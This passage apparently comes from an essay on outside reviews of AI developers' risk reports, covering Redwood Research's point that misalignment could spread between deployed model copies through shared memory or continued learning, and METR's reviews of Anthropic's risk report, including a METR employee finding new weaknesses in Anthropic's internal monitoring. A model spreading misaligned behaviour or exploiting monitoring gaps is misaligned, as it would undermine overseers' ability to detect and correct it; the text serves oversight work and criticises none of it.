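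Outsiders have found such gaps. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that most companies' reports ignore the possibility that misalignment could spread while models are in use. Future models may share memories or keep learning as they work, which would give bad behaviour more ways to spread between copies. The paper credits Anthropic with discussing this in its report on Claude Mythos, so developers can add such a mechanism to their safety cases once someone has described it.

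How well reviewers can search for hazards depends on what they see. METR's review of the August misalignment section was fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can find a bad inference, but they can't easily discover that a filter is off or that a test has internet access.

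Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A METR employee also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to Mowshowitz, found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. This is mildly reassuring about the weaknesses no one has found yet, but Anthropic still has to fix the more severe ones it knows about.
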